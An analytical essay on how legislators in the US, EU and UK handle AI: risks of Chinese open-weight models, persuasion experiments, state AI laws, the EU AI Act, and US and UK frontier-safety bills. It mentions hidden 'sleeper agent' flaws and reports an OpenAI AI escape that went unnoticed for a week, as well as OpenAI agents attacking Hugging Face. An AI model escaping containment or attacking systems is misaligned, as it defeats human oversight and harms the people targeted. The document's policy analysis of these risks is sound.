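People who use a foreign company's AI model can face several risks. The company may store their questions where its government can demand them. It may train the model to give answers that suit that government, or add a separate filter that deletes unwelcome answers. The model may also contain a hidden flaw, such as the "sleeper agents" that Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark about in 2025. Which risks apply depends on how people run the model.

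| How people use a Chinese model | Who receives the questions | Developer's filter on answers | Slant or hidden flaws from training | Later changes by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's app | The developer | Applies | Remain | Possible at any time |
| As an open-weight copy at an American hosting company | The hosting company | Does not apply | Remain | Only if the host installs a new version |
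| As an open-weight copy on their own machines | Nobody else, unless connected software sends them on | Does not apply | Remain | Only if they install a new version |

A downloaded model is a file of numbers and cannot send data to China by itself. But those numbers determine how it answers, so a slant from training comes with the download. Users can reduce a slant they know about by training the model further, but a hidden flaw is harder to remove because they may not know it is there.

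The US House Select Committee on China investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable chatbot had surprised American politicians early in 2025. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the committee's April report, found that the app sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to a Chinese military company, and that the model slanted its results to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law required. It also found that DeepSeek had very probably trained the model partly on the answers of American models, and that the company seemed to have used advanced Nvidia chips, including many that the United States restricted.

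The committee's summary separated the app, which sent data abroad, from the model, which slanted answers. Legislators need this distinction more than any other to regulate foreign models well. Some of the summary's other claims need qualifying. Taipei Times (2025) reports the finding that up to 85% of DeepSeek's responses were altered or suppressed. This figure must refer to politically sensitive questions, on subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, because nobody would use a chatbot that distorted 85% of its answers on everyday subjects.

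The committee had called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek unlawfully copied from American models, but the Republican chairman's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated this as fact. *DeepSeek Unmasked* opened with a claim from an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive" that America led China by about three months, not the 18 that others claimed. Such an executive might gain from restrictions on a Chinese rival, and readers could not weigh that interest without knowing who the executive was.

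Several governments acted before the committee reported, including Taiwan and Australia, which both barred DeepSeek from official devices in early February 2025. Such a ban addresses the risk that officials will type confidential material into the app. But a ban that also covers downloaded copies would stop a government laboratory from studying the model even on a computer with no internet connection, which could not send data out. A ban on official devices also leaves everyone else free to use the app and receive its slanted answers.

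The committee's main recommendation was to tighten export controls on advanced chips. This could slow the development of future Chinese models, but it would not stop DeepSeek's existing app from collecting data or change the answers of a model that people had already downloaded. The members do not seem to have misunderstood this. The committee exists to examine competition with China, which already dominated what Congress said about AI, and it would almost certainly have recommended export controls whatever it believed about slanted answers. Correcting a mistake about DeepSeek's censorship would therefore not have changed the committee's response, so the response does not meet the third condition.

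### The House chairmen and Chinese open-weight models

By 2026 Congress was more concerned about American companies that ran Chinese open-weight models themselves. In April, the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began a joint investigation, and they published the results on 20 November. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also received classified briefings, met academic researchers and consulted American frontier developers, whose models compete with the Chinese ones.

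Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One model summarises about 250,000 customer support cases, and an assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Alibaba does not run the servers, so guests' messages do not pass through it, unlike questions typed into DeepSeek's app, which go to DeepSeek.

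The danger of political influence is also small in this use, because a model with a slanted view of Taiwan can still correctly summarise a complaint about a broken boiler. Hidden flaws matter more, particularly in a coding tool such as Cursor, because a model that occasionally writes insecure code could expose the companies using it to hackers. The committees identified this risk, finding that Chinese models' behaviour and security could "differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is close to Dunn's worry at the hearing 17 months earlier.

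The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese AI with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is fair on price and on the cost of waiting. It is less apt on remote access, because a manufacturer may service and update its equipment after selling it, whereas a downloaded model doesn't change until its user replaces it. The chairmen themselves noted that people can also copy, adapt and rename a model, unlike the equipment, so an investigator may struggle to trace it.

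They also warned that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They said a model by the Chinese company Zhipu could build hacking tools about as well as an American model that had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six, and their stronger argument was that anyone could download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. That is a serious danger, but it concerns criminals and hackers more than political influence.

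The chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A ban would remove the risk of hidden flaws in those sensitive places, while moving the models to American servers would not. American open models would address the reasons companies choose Chinese ones, which the committees found were cost, customisation and performance. A bill advancing in Congress in September would also have promoted American open models and publicised the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

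The chairmen's response seems informed. They knew what open weights were, how copies spread and why tests might miss a flaw, though staff probably drafted much of the text. Someone could accept all their technical claims and still think that cheap models were worth the risk for customer service. The headline of their press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), reflected the evidence less accurately than the investigation did. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

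### How far AI can move opinion

The Foreign Affairs Committee called foreign manipulation of information an existential threat to democracy. On 23 June 2026, a special committee of the European Parliament voted by 20 to nine, with two abstentions, for stronger measures, including a European centre for democratic resilience, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan*. The committee named Russia as the main external threat. EPD, which had lobbied for amendments, praised the committee in *The European Parliament’s Democracy Shield Report* for stressing that "soft policy measures" were not enough. Both committees were concerned with much more than AI, and the European one also considered attacks on infrastructure. But part of the debate is about the fear that AI could change people's votes without their noticing, and two experiments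 in 2026 measured how persuasive AI is.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI model or a person. AI moved their ratings by about 13 or 14 points, compared with 8 for elite debaters and 7 for professional canvassers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the paper's first two studies did reliably better than AI.

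AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the human debaters, and it answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart. This helps a foreign state with a weak case, because the state can invent as many supporting facts as it needs.

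However, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. A state that wanted to influence an election would therefore have to reach voters shortly before it or reach them repeatedly.

The participants had also agreed, for money, to talk to someone who was trying to persuade them, and spent a median of 14 minutes doing so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and a voice mode, and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government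 to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by one percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

The covert version failed mainly because basic income so rarely came up. Only a third of the participants given this version saw any mention of it in the first five weeks, although the researchers had chosen the subject because it fits into talk about jobs and money. They then added an economics news story and suggested topics to every participant's home page, which raised the share to 60%. A passing remark was also less persuasive than a sustained argument. On the researchers' fuller measure of attitudes, the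 covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations across the whole group. If only the 60% who saw a mention had changed their views, their average change would have been 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057, which is less than a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation.

A foreign government would probably find covert persuasion harder still. Participants in the experiment were less likely to bring up the war in Iran than jobs or the economy, so a model with a slant on foreign policy would have had fewer chances to influence them. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that forced the subject into other conversations would risk losing its users.

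The experiment has limits that matter to legislators. The margin of error on the one-point change runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, and a gain near the top of that range could decide a close election. The experiment tested one policy, on voters from three states, over two months. It provides little evidence about fake accounts that start conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a better guide to what may happen when a stranger on a messaging app gets someone to argue about Ukraine for a quarter of an hour, although the account must first get a reply.

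The experiments suggest that legislators have more reason to fear conversations in which AI openly tries to persuade people than a hidden slant in a chatbot used for everyday tasks. This evidence would probably not have changed many MEPs' votes, because the new centre would deal with many other kinds of interference. It could affect what such a centre spends money on, such as finding accounts that approach voters directly.

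Unlike the voters in Velez and colleagues' experiment, legislators and their aides routinely raise political subjects with chatbots. Congressional staff use AI to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The covert chatbot in the experiment had to wait for a chance to bring up politics, but an aide who asks for a briefing on Taiwan has already done so. Both chambers have approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also approved Claude. All four are American, so a foreign state is more likely to reach these aides through planted web pages than through a model of its own. Greene and Shapiro's results suggest that this will seldom happen with ordinary questions. But an aide checking a rumour about a minor Ukrainian official is asking the kind of narrow question that led chatbots to Pravda's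 sites, and should open the pages the chatbot cites before putting the rumour in a senator's speech.

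## AI laws and bills that tested legislators' understanding

Most votes on AI leave little evidence of what legislators knew or which facts influenced them. Five state laws passed between 2019 and 2022 are better documented because Jacobson and colleagues studied the hearings, speeches and votes on them and surveyed state legislators. The laws cover facial recognition and the use of AI in courts, hiring and insurance. National legislators have since taken on larger questions, including loss of control over AI, under heavier lobbying and stronger party pressure.

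### Idaho's risk scores

Some American courts use a risk score to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on AI in these scores. The original bill, sponsored by Republican Greg Chaney, would have required proof that a scoring system was free of bias.

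It is hard to prove that a system is fair, because a court could call the same system fair or biased depending on which measure it chose. Suppose a system scores two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second would go on to commit another crime. The system flags 400 people in the first group, of whom 240 would reoffend, and 200 in the second, of whom 120 would. In both groups 60% of the flagged people would reoffend, so the system looks fair. But it also flags 160 of the 600 people in the first group who would not reoffend (27%), and only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%), so by that measure it looks biased against the first group.

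Idaho's legislators argued about bias in more familiar terms. One opponent denied that the scores took race or nationality into account. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys called biased algorithms "a theoretical potential problem" and said that the existing bail system, which favours people with money, was a real one. After the bill narrowly passed its committee, Chaney dropped the requirement to show that a scoring system was free from bias. He kept the requirement that all documents about a system be public, with no exception for trade secrets, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

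Technical advice probably contributed to the change. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators doubted whether anyone could prove fairness, and that a computer science professor played a key part in the debate. But the change also suited members who denied there was any racial bias to remove. Chaney needed their votes, and might have dropped the duty even if fairness had been easy to prove.

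Lobbying also influenced the bill. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association for companies that insure bail, helped to draft and amend it. Reformers wanted courts to use risk scores to release people without bail, which would take business from those companies. But Clayton's argument that nobody could check a secret formula was correct.

Idaho's solution works best for simple systems. Many risk scores add up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, so a defence lawyer with the formula can recalculate a client's score. The lawyer could not do the same with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

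### Hiring in Illinois

Also in 2019, Illinois required employers who used AI to assess video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. Nobody testified when a House committee considered the bill, and it passed with support from both parties. Consent does not stop a system from marking people down for their accent, and applicants may fear that refusing will hurt their chances of getting the job. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notice alone might leave discrimination in place while giving employers cover to use AI.

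In 2021 legislators required employers who relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person to collect and report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires. These figures can reveal a gap between groups, but not its cause. The law had no means of enforcement, and an employer could avoid the requirement by having a manager make the final choice from the AI's list. Some Republicans still voted against it as a burden on small businesses.

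Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats may have accepted the weak 2019 law because nothing stronger would pass, and Republicans because it endorsed AI in hiring at little cost to business. If so, legislators in both parties knew that the law required little, and ignorance is a poor explanation for its weakness.

### Two laws in Colorado

Colorado's legislators passed a law on insurance pricing in 2021 and one on facial recognition in 2022. No academics testified on the insurance bill, which passed on a party-line vote. Six testified for the facial recognition bill, which won more Republican support, including from some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Much else had also changed, so the academics' testimony may not explain the difference in support.

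| | Insurance pricing (2021) | Facial recognition (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose AI the law covered | Private insurers | Police and public schools |
| Main duties | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | A pause on new purchases, with temporary rules and a working group |
| Academic witnesses | None | Six, all in favour |
| Witnesses who opposed the bill or wanted major changes | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents | A security industry association and the company Clearview AI |
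| Main concern | Racial discrimination | Bias, accuracy and several other risks |

Any of these differences could explain why Republicans supported the facial recognition bill. Insurers had been lobbying for a long time, while Clearview was founded only in 2017. The insurance bill regulated private business, and Republicans often oppose such regulation. The debate over that bill also centred on race, and the parties already disagreed about race. A representative of Colorado's police chiefs supported a pause on buying facial recognition, which may have reassured Republicans more than six professors did.

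The wider support may even have led the academics to testify, instead of resulting from their testimony, since experts may be more willing to testify for a bill that looks likely to pass. All six academics agreed, so the case doesn't show how legislators respond when experts disagree. To measure the academics' effect, researchers would have to brief a random selection of legislators, as Zelizer did with veterans' bills.

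Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their sample would exclude any good bill that died in committee because legislators misunderstood AI.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It classed a program for ranking job applicants as high-risk, but not a spam filter. This made it unclear how to classify a language model, which can rank applicants, filter spam and explain chemistry.

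In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, national governments agreed on their version of the EU's AI Act, which added some provisions on general-purpose AI. MEPs went further in June 2023, voting to make developers of the models underlying products like ChatGPT assess and reduce foreseeable risks. That autumn France and Germany, which had young AI companies to protect, resisted binding rules on the models. Together with Italy, they proposed codes of conduct instead.

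Under the compromise of December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Among the national measures, this one best supports the claim that a gap in understanding shaped a law. The original scheme depended on the assumption that an AI system has a particular purpose. Legislators rewrote the scheme after millions of people had seen otherwise by using ChatGPT, so correcting the assumption seems to have changed their response. The information they needed was already available, because businesses had been using OpenAI's GPT-3 for many different tasks since 2020.

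However, the Commission's officials wrote the first draft, so the gap was already there when the MEPs received it. ChatGPT also made voters care about AI, which gave politicians a new reason to act. Information alone did not settle the matter, because the French, German and Italian governments had also seen ChatGPT and drew a different conclusion.

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine their developers from August 2026. Legislators evidently expected the 10²⁵ threshold to go out of date, because they allowed the Commission to change it and to add models that fall below it.

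### A ban on state laws inside a budget bill

Legislators considering the 2025 budget bill, which contained a ban on state AI laws, could be ignorant of the bill, of existing law or of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known the ban was in the bill. Another member might have read the clause without realising which of their own state's laws it would block. A third might have believed that the AI systems of 2035 would be much like those of 2025.

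One reason Republican leaders put the ban in a budget bill was that this kind of bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Every clause in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. However much they knew about AI, Republicans who disliked the ban then had to weigh it against the tax cuts and border security measures in the same bill.

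Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did know what was in the clause. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for such laws, decided within days that the exemptions were too weak, and helped lead the effort to delete the whole clause. Her objection was about the clause's legal effect and required little knowledge of how a model imitates a voice.

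After Greene learned of the clause, she objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. This was a sound point about the technology, and making it took no technical training. But some supporters of the ban could have agreed with her and still voted for it, because they thought that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down in a race with China. There is little sign that a better understanding of AI would have changed the House vote, though the vote was close enough that the result might have been different if more members had read the bill.

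The Senate's vote to delete the clause ended that version of the ban, but its supporters kept trying. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens", according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the next attempt.

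### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican trained in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main federal duties the draft would have imposed on developers in exchange. The largest developers would have had to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the safety rules could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

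The draft's sponsors had clearly thought about loss of control. Developers would have to report a loss of control, the theft of a model or a failure of its safeguards to a federal centre within 15 days of discovering it. If someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. But because the 15 days would start only at discovery, a developer that took a week to notice an escape, as OpenAI did that summer, could wait until 22 days after the escape began to tell the government.

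The line between developing and using a model is also less clear than the draft implied. Trahan's office said the bill would override part of a California law on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-made content. A developer can build watermarking into a model, but the watermarks are meant to protect people who see the content later. Courts might have had to decide many such cases.

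Most of the opposition was about policy rather than technical mistakes. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the limit on state laws a "generational mistake". His group had already paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state opposing such a limit. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to loss of control but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission on AI found the draft inadequate, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

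The sponsors had published the draft to collect comments, and seven weeks later they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue and kept its strictest duties for those with more than $500 million. A laboratory could have raised billions of dollars from investors, trained a dangerous model and still been exempt because it had not yet sold anything. The new bill corrects this weakness by tying coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to a sponsor's statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

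Another sponsor, Democrat Scott Peters, said that researchers, experts and campaigners had helped to produce a bill that "reflects how this technology works". He did not say which changes they had prompted, and companies could also comment on the draft. The original use of revenue as the threshold may have been deliberate, since California's law on frontier models also sets a $500 million revenue threshold. Still, inviting comments on a draft gives legislators a chance to find gaps before they vote, which they don't get when a clause is buried in a long budget bill.

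Events also exposed a gap in the bill, which would require AI escapes to be reported to the government but would not require measures to prevent them. The sponsors introduced it in the week that news broke of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. In August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

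The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later step. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. By then, OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to urge them to pass a safety law, and three senators were negotiating a separate bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Democrats, so they could introduce it again, but new committee leaders would decide whether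 it advanced.

### A British ban on superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in 2026. ControlAI, which had briefed many parliamentarians, drafted it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligent AI in Britain, restrict work that could lead to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

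The bill bans systems capable of seriously damaging national security by bypassing or disabling human authorities. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it, so a company might not learn that it had committed the crime until the system existed. The bill's limits on earlier work address this, but they would need to be based on something a company can measure in advance. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but a threshold based on it would probably become outdated, as the EU's is likely to.

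Sobel told MPs that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", which is a fair description of the science. He then called it "a force so uncontrollable" that it would endanger the country if anyone developed it there. This is a stronger claim, because researchers might find a method of control before anyone builds such a system. If control is impossible, only a permanent ban makes sense, but if the problem is just unsolved, Parliament could allow development once a company had shown that it had a solution.

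Correcting this point might not change Sobel's mind, since a person can support a ban because the problem is unsolved and the stakes are high. The bill will probably fail, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support and the government has rejected this one. Its failure would not show that other MPs misunderstand the danger. A national ban would also leave most AI development untouched, because Britain hosts only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. The bill's duty to seek a worldwide ban suggests that its drafters knew this.

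### Whether legislators can keep pace

In an October 2026 magazine essay, *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Rusbridger argues that AI is too complex and fast-moving for politicians to oversee. He cites a congressman who asked the head of Google about an iPhone, which Apple makes, and a senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg about sending email through WhatsApp, which does not handle email. He adds that most British and American lawmakers did not understand bulk surveillance in 2013, and that few MPs understood the financial products that brought down banks in 2008.

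Famous blunders are a biased sample because people rarely share videos of competent questions. Some may not be blunders. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked Zuckerberg how Facebook made money without charging its users, he may have wanted the answer on the record. Rusbridger's estimate that only one of the 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies came from ChatGPT, which is less reliable than checking the MPs' careers.

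AI developments can outpace a parliamentary inquiry. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, began an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It held ten evidence sessions, received more than 70 written submissions and had a law professor as its adviser. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out 14 months after the inquiry began and acknowledged that "no report can keep pace" with AI. The summer's incidents happened after the committee finished taking evidence.

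Legislators already regulate drugs and aircraft, though few members of Congress could assess a drug trial or the design of a wing. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a medicine works before they sell it, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration judge the evidence. An aircraft manufacturer must likewise satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design is safe. In both cases, legislators set the requirement and leave the technical details to specialists, who can update them without a new law.

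On this view, an AI law can last if it states a result and lets a regulator decide how to test for it. MEPs did something similar by letting the Commission revise the computing threshold. The Great American AI Act would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and allowed it to hire technical experts under special rules. The centre would also have licensed outside auditors to inspect the largest developers at least twice a year. Legislators voting for such a system need to understand what can go wrong and who could notice it, but they don't need to know how to train a model.

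### When delegation fails

Delegating technical detail works only if the regulator is competent, independent and powerful enough to refuse a company. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates the regulators that deal with AI. It also found that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their models, although those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. The committee therefore asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. Until Parliament creates one, there may be no regulator to handle the technical detail that MPs delegate.

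Regulators can also know too little. Rusbridger points out that financial regulators and bank boards understood the products behind the 2008 crash no better than MPs did, because the expertise was inside the firms. The FAA had plenty of engineers, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully explain a piece of flight software to the agency, and two crashes linked to that software killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress then tightened the certification rules. Its members did not need to understand the software to see that the FAA had left too much of the checking to Boeing.

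The Great American AI Act carried a similar risk because developers would have hired their own auditors, although the auditors would have needed a federal licence. Secrecy can also weaken trust, since members of Congress cannot judge whether to rely on a review if they do not know what the reviewers check. In September 2026, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish details of its voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, according to LaCasse.

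Disagreement among experts is a separate problem that a better regulator cannot solve. Scientists broadly agree on how to test whether a medicine works, but they have no accepted test for whether people could keep control of a much more capable AI system. The draft American law would have asked auditors to judge whether a company's plans achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic-risk mitigation". An auditor can estimate a risk, but deciding how much risk of a catastrophe the public should accept is a political choice, which Congress would have delegated along with the technical detail.

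Legislators can partly avoid this problem by imposing duties that make sense whichever experts are right. Idaho's legislators did this when they required openness instead of proof of fairness. A duty to report an AI system's escape is also useful both to people who expect a catastrophe and to people who doubt it. Decisions to stop a system are harder to postpone. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. If half of the secretary's advisers expected a model to escape control within weeks and the other half thought that impossible, the secretary would have to choose between them, and it would help to know beforehand how cautious Congress wanted the secretary to be.
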